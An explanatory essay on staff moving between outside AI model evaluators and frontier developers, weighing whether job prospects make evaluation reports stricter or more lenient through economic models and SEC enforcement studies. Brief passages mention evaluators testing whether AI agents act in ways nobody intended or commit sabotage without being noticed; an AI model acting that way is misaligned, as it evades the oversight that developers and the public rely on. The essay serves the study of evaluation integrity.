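# The revolving door between AI evaluators and frontier AI developers

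## Who tests frontier AI models, and where testers work next

The revolving door is the movement of staff, in either direction, between firms and the bodies that judge them. The phrase usually refers to government regulators, but people also move between frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), and the outside organisations that test those models for danger. Some testers used to work for a developer, and many could plausibly work for one next. The common worry is that a person who hopes for a job at a company will go easy on it. Some economists expect such a person to be stricter, because strict work would show a future employer what they can do.

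### What an evaluator delivers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems or of the organisations that operate them. It counts a model as "frontier" if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. Here, an evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that does this kind of work.

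Much of the testing consists of giving the model tasks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), probably the best-known evaluation body, has mostly measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from making small code edits to completing whole research projects without human help. More recently it has also studied whether agents might do things that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. The evaluator gets access to the model, runs the tasks, scores the results and then uses judgement to decide what the scores mean. If a model fails at a dangerous task nine times in ten, for example, one evaluator might truthfully write that it cannot do the task reliably, and another that it sometimes can.

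Testers usually produce a written report. In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and a summary of the changes METR had recommended to OpenAI's safety experiments on an openly released model. Developers also include test results in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its behaviour and risks. METR tells job applicants that its best-known measure, the length of task a model can complete, appears in system cards and informs government policy.

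A favourable report is worth money to the developer. In a paper that argues for more auditing, Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluation bodies, list the benefits: trust from business customers and government agencies that hesitate to adopt AI, an advantage when bidding for contracts, evidence that may help in court, and the risk data that insurers want before they offer cover. An unfavourable report reduces some of these benefits, and the problems it identifies can take time to fix. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in models that developers then dealt with before release. This work occupies engineers while competitors carry on. Brundage and colleagues also describe pressure on developers' own safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outside evaluators probably feel some of this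 pressure at times.

Most of this testing is still voluntary. Developers grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. States are starting to legislate, though. According to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), Illinois adopted an auditing regime in July 2026 that measures companies against their own promises, and a Massachusetts bill would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months.

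### The evaluation bodies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is funded by donations but accepts none from AI companies or frontier developers' employees. It has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it uses these companies' models heavily, free of charge.

Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The firm wrote in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, and that it refuses work where the fee depends on the result.

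Governments also run testing bodies. Britain has the AI Security Institute, which also helps fund METR, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

In the autumn of 2026, some outside evaluators began to work much closer to the developers. An embedded evaluator has workspace and access inside the developer similar to an employee's. Anthropic pledged to give evaluators this access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. An evaluator who works among a developer's staff will get to know some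 of the people who do the hiring.

### A small labour market

Few people have the skills for this work. METR had 35 staff in August 2026. Its head, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, told Business Insider that she would have liked to make the team many times larger and could raise the money to do it, but lacked candidates. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) relayed the interview in Chinese. Irwin found the same shortage among the organisations that would have to staff the new auditing regimes. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of the relevant skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one".

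A handful of developers appear to employ most of the people with the skills to test frontier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* put OpenAI's workforce at roughly 4,000. The headline figures in Kabir (2026), *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, imply that Anthropic has about 5,300 workers. Most of these people do not test models for danger, so company head counts are a crude measure of where the expertise is. But even if only one in fifty did some kind of safety testing, Anthropic alone would have about three times as many testers as METR has staff.

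The jobs on the two sides are also similar. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertises a job on the team that studies whether models do what people intend. The job covers assessments of new models before release and "coordination with third-party evaluators", so whoever fills it may work alongside the people who deal with METR or Apollo Research during an evaluation. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) advertises a job building test environments for the risks of AI agents and researching automated red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. An experienced outside evaluator would be a natural applicant for either job.

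Salaries do not differ much. In a posting from March 2026, METR (2026) advertised base pay of $285,548 to $503,116 for its technical staff and was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers. Both Anthropic vacancies offer $350,000 to $500,000, so METR's range starts about $64,000 lower and ends about $3,000 higher. On its *Careers* page, METR promises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs", which is accurate on this evidence.

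Anthropic's advertised salary range covers only base pay. Its package also includes equity, a share in the ownership of the company, which a nonprofit cannot offer. METR acknowledged this in an older job posting, which described its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco area "excluding equity". At the developers, equity can be worth more than the salary. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per worker in 2025, which Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, called the highest of any technology start-up in history. That is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public. The figure comes from financial data that OpenAI showed to investors and the Wall Street Journal reported. Anthropic's employee costs were $107,000 per worker per month, as Kabir reported in November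 2026. Over a year that would be nearly $1.3 million, more than two and a half times the top of the advertised salary range.

These figures are company-wide averages, which a few very large equity grants can raise, and they may include employer costs that employees never receive. A safety researcher who leaves METR for Anthropic would therefore not necessarily gain an extra $800,000 a year. The gap is probably still large, and almost all of it is equity.

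For most evaluators who want to stay in the field and earn more, the obvious employers are the companies whose models they test. They have perhaps half a dozen such options, whereas a restaurant inspector who wants a better-paid job can choose among thousands of restaurants, most of which they have never inspected. Not every evaluator wants to work for a developer, however. METR recruits people who think that AI could be very dangerous, and some of them have turned down or given up a developer's pay to work there.

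### Moving in, moving out, and the prospect of moving

Complaints about evaluators' ties to developers often treat several different issues as one. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing testing groups as too close to the top companies. She mentions one job move, by an employee who had recently left Anthropic for METR. AI companies and safety officials answered that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to judging what models can do. That is a reasonable defence of hiring from developers, but it does not address where evaluators go afterwards.

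A person who moves from a developer to an evaluation body brings knowledge of how the company trains and tests its models, which an outsider might need months to learn. They may also bring friendships, a grudge, unsold shares, or a habit of seeing risk the way the company does. These ties come from the person's past, and the evaluation body can find out about most of them by reading a CV and asking about shareholdings. It can then give the case to somebody else. Apollo Research already takes people off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company under test.

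When someone moves from an evaluation body to a developer, the damage comes after the move. The evaluation body loses someone it will struggle to replace, and the developer gains someone who knows how the tests work and perhaps where they are weak. The move cannot by itself change reports the person had already finished.

The prospect of a job at a developer can influence what an evaluator writes. For example, an evaluator might be writing up the model that failed nine times in ten. She has never worked for the developer, owns none of its shares and has no offer from it, but she thinks she might apply there next year. If that thought affects which of the two true sentences she writes, it does so while the report is still in draft and the developer is still deciding whether to release the model. It could affect her choice even if she never applies or is turned down, in which case a count of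 evaluators who left for developers would not include her.

The prospect of a job at a developer is also much harder to manage than a past job or a shareholding. A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge fairly also stands to gain or lose by the verdict, even if they judge perfectly well. METR undertakes to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it has been unable to remove. An evaluator can declare shares in a developer, and her employer can verify them, but a disclosure form is unlikely to reveal a hope of working there that she has mentioned to nobody and may hardly have admitted to herself.

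### Two hypotheses about the effect

If evaluators think about their next job while they write, whether they write more favorably depends on what they believe the next employer wants.

On the rent-seeking hypothesis, people who judge firms go easy on them to win jobs or useful contacts. For example, a food inspector who would like to run hygiene for a hotel chain might ignore a refrigerator that is a few degrees too warm in one of its kitchens, putting the public at risk in the hope that the manager will remember her. If enough inspectors do this for long enough, the result is capture, where a body meant to check an industry serves that industry's interests. Capture can also come about in other ways, such as through dependence on the industry for money or information.

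The human-capital hypothesis also assumes that people who judge firms want private jobs later, but it predicts the opposite behaviour. They work harder or more strictly because later employers pay for skill. For example, a tax inspector who hopes to join an accountancy firm checks every return carefully and finds errors that her colleagues miss. The firm's clients want an adviser who knows what a good inspector would find, and her record of finding errors is the best proof that she does. On this view, the prospect of a private job improves public work, and a rule against taking such jobs might make that work worse.

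Economists have built formal models of both hypotheses, and both could plausibly apply to AI. Anthropic's safeguards vacancy requires the same skill that a tough evaluation demonstrates, which fits the human-capital hypothesis. But a job advertisement doesn't show whether the hiring manager would be less willing to hire an evaluator who had delayed one of the company's launches.

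## How the prospect of a job can make a report stricter or more lenient

A strict report can earn an evaluator a reputation for skill but lose her the goodwill of the company it delays. A simple model helps show when each effect is likely to matter more.

### One evaluator, one report

Suppose an evaluator earns w a year now and would earn W at a developer. She is choosing between a strict version of a report and a lenient one. The strict version raises her chance of an offer by a, because it displays skill, and lowers it by b, because it harms the firm that might make the offer. Compared with the lenient version, it changes her expected pay next year by

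(a − b) × (W − w).

The pay gap, W − w, is positive for anyone the money might tempt, so the sign depends only on a − b. If skill counts for more than offence, the prospect of a job encourages her to be stricter, as the human-capital hypothesis predicts; if offence counts for more, it encourages her to be more lenient. A bigger pay gap strengthens either effect, so very high pay at the developers is not by itself a reason to expect lenient reports.

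Suppose w is $300,000 and W is $900,000, so each percentage point in her chance of an offer is worth $6,000 a year. Suppose also that a strict, accurate report raises that chance by 6 points because it shows her skill, but lowers it by 10 because it offends the developer. The net loss of 4 points reduces her expected pay by $24,000 a year, or $96,000 in total if she would expect to stay at the developer for four years.

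Paying evaluators more helps, but only partly. Brezis and Weiss (1997) point out that a regulator's salary cannot affect his behaviour while he is in the job, because he receives it whatever he decides. In the model, the evaluator's salary, w, matters only as the income she would give up by leaving. Raising it to $500,000 cuts her loss from $24,000 to $16,000 but does not eliminate it.

Most evaluators would also give up some money to avoid writing a report they thought misleading, and $24,000 may not be enough to change their minds. But this reluctance is weakest where the evidence leaves room for judgement. Hiding a test result is plainly dishonest, whereas the evaluator could write either of the two true sentences about the model that failed nine times in ten without feeling guilty. If job prospects matter, they probably mainly affect wording, emphasis and the choice of what to test.

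### What changes the balance

In the example, the evaluator has one possible employer, the developer whose model she is testing. If half her chances lay instead with a rival that doesn't mind a strict report on another company's model, the offence would subtract 5 points while the skill would still add 6, and the strict report would be worth $6,000 to her. With six equally likely employers, it would be worth $26,000.

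That result depends on the rivals being indifferent to the strict report. An evaluator who finds a flaw in one company's model will probably look for it in the others' next, and those companies may prefer to hire someone who won't. If each of the five rivals minds half as much as the developer under test, the strict report is worth about $1,000 to the evaluator, which is almost no incentive. Or the rivals may be pleased to see a competitor delayed. It is hard to know which, and their reaction affects the incentive more than the number of employers does.

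An employer that builds no models has less reason to take offence at a strict report. An insurer or a law firm that advises on AI would pay only for the evaluator's skill, which is worth $36,000 on these numbers. The nearest precedent comes from trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) found that lawyers who left for firms that defend companies against the SEC had, if anything, enforced more aggressively.

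Both effects shrink if a large team writes the report, several people review it, and nobody outside can tell who insisted on the warning. Leaving the names off a report hides the evaluator's role from a rival, which sees only the published document, but the developer's staff have usually dealt with her for weeks and know who raised the problem. If each employer in the earlier two-employer example accounts for half of the 6 points she gains from skill, leaving her name off loses her the rival's 3 points, and she still bears the 5 points of offence. A strict report that was worth $6,000 to her now costs her $12,000. A rule that keeps names off reports to protect evaluators from pressure could therefore make leniency more attractive.

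### What an employer learns when nothing goes wrong

An employer who wants accurate people has to be able to identify them. Weather forecasters are easy to judge because their predictions can be checked within a day. AI evaluators are harder to judge because the failures they worry about most are rare, and a long period without one provides very little evidence of who is good at predicting them.

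Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous in a way that would become obvious after release. A careful evaluator catches 90% of them and a careless one 30%, and for simplicity neither raises false alarms. The careful evaluator will clear a model that then fails in 0.1% of cases, and the careless one in 0.7%. An employer who starts with even odds that a candidate is careful looks at one of her past assessments and sees no such embarrassment. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is careful is now

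0.999 / (0.999 + 0.993) ≈ 50.15%.

After twenty assessments with no embarrassment, it has risen to about 53%. If 30% of models were dangerous, it would have risen to 98% after the same twenty assessments.

A failure would be much more informative. If a model she cleared fails, the probability that she is careful drops from 50% to 12.5%. But at these rates an employer would see this happen only about once in 250 assessments. Warnings are even harder to judge, because if the developer fixes the danger she warned of, nobody finds out whether it would have caused a failure.

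Rating agencies have a similar problem with bonds that seldom default. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, from *Ratings Quality Over the Business Cycle*, the value of an agency's reputation depends partly on the default risk of the securities it rates and on how hard employers are competing for analysts.

A strict report offends the developer as soon as it delays a launch, while proof that the report was accurate may take years or never arrive. The evaluator can therefore get credit for skill only from what an employer can check from the report itself. A developer's engineers can repeat a working attack on a model's safeguards in an afternoon and be impressed by it, but they can't check an estimate that the model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the same way. So job prospects probably encourage strictness about flaws that an evaluator can demonstrate more than strictness about rare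 disasters, where the public most needs it.

### Models in which the job prospect helps

Theorists also disagree about whether the prospect of a job makes a report stricter or more lenient. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) contrasts older work, in which firms hire people in return for favours, with three papers (by Che, by Salant, and by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro) in which firms also hire for expertise.

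*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) is about a regulator who may later work in the industry and may also collude with the firm she regulates. The prospect of an industry job can improve her work in two ways. She invests in expertise that the industry values, which also makes her a better regulator, and she may regulate more aggressively to show the firm how well qualified she is.

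More surprisingly, Che finds that a government may gain by tolerating some collusion. A regulator who has found nothing has nothing to bargain with, so the hope of a private deal gives her a reason to look harder, and when a deal falls through she reports what she found. As an invented example, suppose an inspector finds and reports 20 violations a year with no hope of a deal, but finds 60 with that hope. If half the deals succeed, she still reports 30, and the public is better off. If more than two thirds succeed, she reports fewer than 20 and the argument fails. It also fails if she would have looked just as hard anyway, which seems likely for many people who go into AI safety.

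In *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995), the benefit of the revolving door is investment by the regulated firm. Managers and regulators meet repeatedly, and each side's actions can depend on what happened before. If both serve fixed terms that end together, the firm has very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and a revolving door can improve the firm's performance. For example, a power company must spend heavily on a plant and then trust the regulator to let it charge enough to recover the cost. People who expect to deal with one another again have a reason to keep their word. This is a respectable argument for the revolving door in public utilities, but it is weaker for AI evaluation, because the public wants an honest report from an evaluator and doesn't particularly need her to make the developer feel safe about investing.

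*Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2011) comes closer to the situation of AI evaluators. In its model, analysts start at a rating agency and then either stay or move to a bank. The agency can motivate them with incentive pay but gets none of the benefit if they leave. Ratings become more accurate when the agency monitors its analysts more. They also become more accurate when banks are more profitable, because a more valuable bank job gives analysts more reason to be good at rating. A greater chance of leaving can raise or lower accuracy. One plausible reason is that it gives analysts more reason to build their skills but gives the agency less reason to pay for them.

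*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) points out that workers in Che's model and in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's cannot affect their own chance of switching sectors. The reward for skill presumably comes from being worth more after the move. These models therefore leave out much of the worry about AI evaluators, which is that a developer might decide not to hire someone because of what she wrote.

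### How hiring can reward leniency without a deal

*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the usual argument for expecting capture, which is that regulated firms are better organised than the public and better able to supply the rewards that regulators want. A developer can offer evaluators jobs, which most of the people an unsafe model might harm cannot do. But the argument has a gap, because by the time a firm decides whom to hire, it already has its lenient report and no obvious reason to reward the evaluator for it.

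*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021) models a firm that deals with a succession of experts, each of whom serves for a single period. The firm wants approval for a product that may be unsafe. An expert who finds evidence of danger can report it or, at some disadvantage to himself, conceal it, but he cannot fabricate evidence. Afterwards, the firm may offer him a job. If the firm will never face another expert, it pays him no more than other employers would, so he gains nothing by concealing evidence.

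Repetition changes this, because everybody can see whom the firm hires. An expert who watches his lenient predecessor move into a well-paid job expects the same treatment. If the firm ever fails to reward leniency, later experts report everything they find. A firm that cares enough about future approvals will therefore keep paying. The most it can credibly promise, above what the expert could earn elsewhere, is

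δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη),

where G is the firm's gain from approval, q the probability that the product is unsafe and η the probability that the evidence is impossible to hide. The remaining term, δ, is the weight the firm gives to the next encounter, and it is higher when encounters are frequent. De Chiara and Schwarz draw their graphs with q = 0.5, η = 0.8, G = 20 and a concealment cost of 0.5. With those values, capture becomes possible once δ reaches about 0.23. At δ = 0.9 the firm could promise a premium of 2.8, more than five times what concealment costs the expert.

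The prospect of a job can influence an expert's report without anyone proposing a deal. A hidden bribe would be less effective than a job, because later experts could not see whether the firm had paid it. The firm can also always say that it hired the expert for his skill, which may well be true.

This is the most worrying of the five models for AI, because its conditions seem to hold. Developers release models often, they deal with a handful of evaluation bodies, and the field is so small that everyone hears who has moved where. But evaluators would need to see a pattern in whom the developers hire, and with only a few moves a year, one or two well-known critics getting good jobs would break that pattern. De Chiara and Schwarz also find that capture is harder when nobody yet knows how able an expert is and the industry most values the experts who are best at finding problems, because an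 expert who conceals evidence gives up a chance to show that ability. Capture is also harder when the damage is discovered later, though the Bayes example suggests that AI evaluators can't rely on that.

Their preferred remedy is to let an expert join the industry only if he has reported something unfavourable. This removes the reward for silence and keeps some of the benefit of experts taking their knowledge into industry, which a ban on all such moves would lose. But an evaluator who wanted a developer's salary would then have a strong reason to find something wrong.

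### Strict reports and accurate reports

An evaluator's job is to be right, and one who wants to look skilled can be wrong by being too strict. De Chiara and Schwarz rule this out by assuming that experts cannot forge evidence. They acknowledge that if experts could, rewards for unfavourable reports might lead to false accusations and extortion, and they recommend evidence that other experts can review. Other experts can check much of an AI evaluation, but often not the judgement about what the results mean.

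Suppose an evaluator flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If 1% of models are dangerous, then out of 1,000 models she raises 9 correct warnings and 99 false alarms. To impress future employers, she becomes stricter and flags every dangerous model and 20% of safe ones. She now catches one more dangerous model but raises 99 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile if the failure she prevents would do more than 99 times the harm of a false alarm, which might be true of a catastrophe but not of an embarrassing chatbot answer. An employer who only notices how many problems she finds will reward her whether or not the change is worthwhile.

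In *The revolving door*, Zheng gives another reason regulators might be too strict. Those who plan to sell advice after they leave have an incentive to expand the market for it, by bringing more cases or by preferring complex rules to simple ones. An evaluator who hoped to become a compliance consultant would similarly benefit from a testing regime that few people could understand. She would be strict mainly to create demand for her advice, rather than to show her skill, and the public might gain nothing.

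There is some evidence that an employer can reward accuracy and penalise strictness at the same time. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016) studied analysts at the rating agency Moody's. They found that accurate analysts were more likely to be promoted and that analysts who downgraded often were less likely to be. Those who were accurate without being overly negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. These promotions took place inside a single company, so they are not direct evidence about outside offers. But they closely resemble the a and b of the model, and an ambitious analyst at Moody's would have learned to be accurate while limiting downgrades, even correct ones.

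### Who leaves

Comparing evaluators who later joined developers with those who stayed is a seriously flawed way to find out which effect is larger. Bond and Glode's model shows why stricter reports from those who left would not be good evidence that the prospect of a job made them strict.

Workers in the model vary in skill and choose between banking and regulation. Regulation has some extra attraction, such as public service or the chance to learn. In the version that covers a whole career, working in regulation makes a young worker more likely to become highly skilled. Banks pay more for skill than regulators do, but changing jobs is costly. When that cost is moderate, moving is worthwhile only for regulators who have become highly skilled, so the best regulators leave in mid-career. No regulator in the model makes a report more lenient to please a bank or stricter to impress one. If skilled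 regulators also catch more misconduct, those who leave will have stricter records, even though the prospect of a job did not affect how anyone did the work.

Comparing evaluators who left for developers with those who stayed can even make the effect look like its opposite. In a hypothetical group of 100 evaluators, 30 would find 8 problems in a typical model and 70 would find 4. All of them hope for a job at a developer, so each leaves 2 problems out of every report. The developers hire the 30 who find more. A researcher who compares the records finds that leavers reported 6 problems and stayers only 2, and might conclude that the revolving door makes people strict. The comparison misses the omitted problems because the stayers were hoping for jobs too.

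Selection can also work the other way. METR recruits worried people, and those who come to worry less may be the ones who move to a developer. Their last reports would look lenient because they had changed their minds, whether or not they wanted the money. This recruitment also casts doubt on whether Bond and Glode's prediction that the less skilled become regulators applies here, because they assume that everyone finds the work equally attractive.

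Research on US federal regulators shows how hard the effects are to separate. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) found in *Navigating the Revolving Door* that senior officials who move between government and business enforce more strictly than those who don't. But the officials who move also manage more complex regulations, so the two groups were not doing the same job.

A report may be lenient for reasons unrelated to jobs. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argued that public-spirited officials who dislike criticism will make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes. Her data on American utility regulators fitted this explanation and counted against regulatory capture. An AI evaluator might likewise soften a paragraph because she dreads the developer's complaints, even if she has no thought of working there.

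A better test compares how an evaluator treats the company that later hires her with how she treats the other companies she judges in the same period. If she is easier on her future employer, her general skill and temperament can't explain the difference. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but, as far as the data showed, not those of other companies. This test is still imperfect, since an analyst may apply to a company because she honestly thinks well of it.

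## SEC trial lawyers who left for defence firms

The best-known evidence that the prospect of a future job can make people stricter comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices America's financial markets and public companies. deHaan and colleagues tracked the careers of SEC lawyers and compared the cases they had brought at the agency. They asked whether the lawyers who left for certain firms had been tougher in general. They could not check how lawyers had treated their future employers, because none of the lawyers joined a firm they had faced in court.

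The detailed results are in a September 2014 manuscript. The abstract of the published version, *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), gives the same main conclusion and exceptions.

### Following 336 lawyers

deHaan and colleagues started from a list of 865 SEC actions over false accounts. In one, the SEC accused eight people at a Missouri trucking company of inventing customer orders, which it said made up nearly half of the money the company claimed to be owed. The researchers kept only civil lawsuits from 1990 to 2007, because federal court records name the SEC's lawyers and the records of its in-house administrative proceedings do not. After they dropped cases with missing data, they had 284 cases and 336 lawyers. Most cases involved more than one lawyer, so the statistics use 666 pairs of a lawyer and a case.

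Two research assistants separately looked up each lawyer's career in legal directories, professional networking sites and disclosure letters obtained from the SEC, and a third settled disagreements. When they finished in July 2011, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

Some law firms do a lot of SEC work and others almost none. To measure this, the researchers counted how many of the sample's cases each firm had defended. Latham & Watkins had defended six, so a lawyer who went there scored six. A lawyer who stayed at the SEC, or joined a firm that had defended none of the cases, scored zero.

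They used three measures of how tough a case's outcome was:

- **Damages.** This is the money the SEC collected, both penalties and illegal profits handed back. The average was $5.8 million but the median only $84,000, and in a quarter of the pairs the SEC collected nothing.
- **Criminal proceedings.** The SEC cannot bring criminal charges itself, but it can refer a case to the Department of Justice. Criminal proceedings accompanied 45% of the pairs.
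- **A charge against the chief executive.** The SEC named the chief executive personally in 54% of the pairs. Executives tend to fight such charges hard, and a lawyer who brings one may antagonise influential people.

The study did not count wins because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement might mean either that the SEC's lawyer was lenient or that the defendant was frightened.

The researchers then compared outcomes while controlling for the company's size and finances, the severity of the misconduct, press coverage, the number of SEC lawyers, the year, and each lawyer's law school and experience. If lawyers who later joined specialist defence firms still got tougher outcomes in their cases, the prospect of such a job might be the reason. But lawyers don't join firms at random, so this inference holds only if the controls capture everything else that matters.

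### Tougher outcomes for some of the leavers

Before any controls, the percentages rise steadily with the amount of SEC work the future employer did. Each of the last three rows includes the rows beneath it.

| What the lawyer did later | Lawyer-case pairs | Criminal proceedings | Chief executive charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the SEC or left for other work | 478 | 42% | 52% |
| Joined any law firm | 188 | 51% | 60% |
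| Joined a firm that had defended at least two of the cases | 59 | 56% | 73% |
| Joined a firm that had defended at least four | 33 | 63% | 82% |

With the controls, cases handled by lawyers who left for law firms of any kind were not reliably more likely to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. They were also no more likely to result in damages, but when the SEC did collect damages, the amount was about 56% higher.

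The lawyers who joined specialist firms did better on all three measures. Joining a firm that had defended two cases rather than one was associated with damages an estimated 28% higher, and with a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The last two figures are probably percentage points.

The 28% figure looks too high. The regression uses the logarithm of the number of cases, which rises by less than one unit when the number goes from one to two. If the researchers first added one to each count, as people often do when many counts are zero, their coefficient implies an increase of about 12%.

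The damages result is also the least robust of the three. It disappeared when the researchers ranked law firms by prestige instead of by SEC work, and also when they replaced the controls for each year with a single marker for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened corporate accounting rules. The other two results held after both changes, although the one for chief executives was never very strong. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce one at least that large about 6% of the time.

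### Washington, well-connected defence firms and the final year

deHaan and colleagues looked for rent-seeking where they thought the temptation would be strongest, and found some signs of it.

About a third of the lawyers worked in Washington, close to the senior officials whom a defence lawyer might later want to influence. Outside Washington, lawyers who later left for specialist firms had clearly more criminal proceedings linked to their cases than their colleagues did. In Washington the difference was roughly zero, so the lawyers who left for these firms do not seem to have been softer than those who stayed. Damages and charges against chief executives showed no such contrast between Washington and elsewhere. This pattern is fairly weak evidence of rent-seeking, since headquarters may have handled criminal referrals differently.

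In the other exception, the SEC collected lower damages when the defending firms employed more of its former lawyers. If the researchers took logarithms in the same way as before, damages were about 42% lower when the best-connected defending firm employed two former SEC lawyers rather than one. Criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives did not vary reliably with the number of former SEC lawyers at the defending firms.

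The test behind this result counted former SEC lawyers at the firms defending the case. The SEC lawyers who accepted the lower damages may never have left the agency. They may have been doing friends a favour, or the former SEC lawyers may have known how little the SEC would settle for. People often misdescribe the result. Cox and Thomas present it as evidence about SEC lawyers who went on to join firms with many former colleagues, as does the manuscript's own introduction.

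Wyatt (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Study Questions Risk of S.E.C. Revolving Door* that the research found firms with many SEC alumni got no easier treatment.

The results for a lawyer's final year also changed between drafts. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) examined the 2012 draft in *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013). In that draft, lawyers in their last year before joining a law firm collected lower damages, charged fewer chief executives and won less often. POGO suspected that some were trying to please a future employer. One of the researchers behind the draft replied that the lawyers might just "slack off" once they had made their reputations.

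By 2014 only the result for chief executives remained. The odds of a chief executive being charged were about 62% lower in cases that ended within a year of the lawyer's departure. The researchers also compared 15 lawyers' final-year cases with the same lawyers' earlier cases and found no reliable difference, but with so few lawyers they would probably have missed all but a very large difference. These data also can't show whether a lawyer was being lenient or lazy.

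### What a defence firm pays for

These lawyers joined firms that defended clients against the SEC, rather than the companies they had punished. A defence firm loses nothing when an SEC lawyer wins a large penalty from another firm's client, and it may even gain, because frightened companies buy more legal advice. Such a firm also wants to offer its clients lawyers known for winning tough cases. In the terms of the earlier model, strictness raised these lawyers' chances of being hired by displaying their skill, and it offended almost no prospective employers.

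DeHaan and colleagues found that nobody in the sample had joined a direct opponent, so it contains no clear example of what critics fear most, someone being lenient to the organisation that later hires them. They also looked for lawyers who had joined a close associate of an opponent, meaning a firm that had defended a case alongside it. They found four, and in three of these cases the two firms worked together only after the lawyer had left the SEC. The researchers suggest that lawyers avoid moves that would look blatant.

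Some SEC lawyers go to work directly for companies that the SEC regulates. POGO cites a former SEC litigator who became an in-house lawyer at Bank of America and represented it in several SEC enforcement matters. In the study, such a lawyer would have counted as a non-revolver, along with the lawyers who stayed. The researchers told POGO that the 37 people who left for other work had gone to government agencies, universities and businesses unconnected with the SEC. They also reported that counting every leaver as a revolver made little difference to the results. This reasonably answers the complaint about categories, but it does not show how lawyers behave when they hope a defendant will hire them.

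Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's head of enforcement, gave a different reason why leniency wouldn't help regulators get hired. He told Wyatt that companies hire former regulators for their expertise and their credibility within the agency, which they would lack if they had cut corners. This is plausible, but an employer who wants credibility inside the SEC is partly buying influence. The two hypotheses are hard to separate because a record of toughness may make a former official's later request for leniency persuasive.

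A lawyer could also be tough and accommodating in the same case. Cox and Thomas quote the law professor Donald Langevoort, who thought the shrewdest enforcers push hard but "still leave something on the table" for the opposing lawyer to take credit for. Suppose an SEC lawyer could get $10 million from a company, when most of his colleagues would get $6 million. If he settles for $8 million, the defence lawyer can tell her client that she saved it $2 million. The researchers would record an unusually tough outcome, even though the SEC lawyer had done a favour for somebody who might hire him.

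Few SEC lawyers seem to join plaintiffs' firms, which sue companies on behalf of investors and also need people who can prove fraud. Platt (2021), a law professor at the University of Kansas, calls this route "the non-revolving door". He examined the SEC backgrounds of lawyers at leading plaintiffs' firms and the later careers of people who were SEC enforcement attorneys in 2015. If every employer valued toughness, more SEC lawyers would probably make this move. Plaintiffs' firms may have fewer openings or offer less secure pay, so the shortage of such moves does not prove that defence firms are buying contacts. But it suggests that skill at prosecuting companies is worth most to the people who defend them, perhaps because they mainly value knowledge of how the SEC works.

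Even a defence firm may stop valuing toughness in former SEC lawyers if its clients object. According to Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Lawyers Face Fallout as Crypto Industry Pushes Back*, some people in the cryptocurrency business hold individual SEC lawyers responsible for aggressive lawsuits. John Deaton, a prominent cryptocurrency lawyer, asked why private firms should reward them. William McLucas, a former SEC enforcement director, called the backlash unprecedented and inappropriate. A law firm that expects to lose clients by hiring a strict former official has interests much closer to those of the companies the official pursued.

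### Better lawyers or harder work

Specialist firms may have hired the best lawyers, who would have been just as tough without the prospect of a private job. The lawyer had attended a prestigious law school in 42% of the pairs involving lawyers who joined the most specialised firms, compared with 17% of the pairs involving lawyers who stayed or left for other work.

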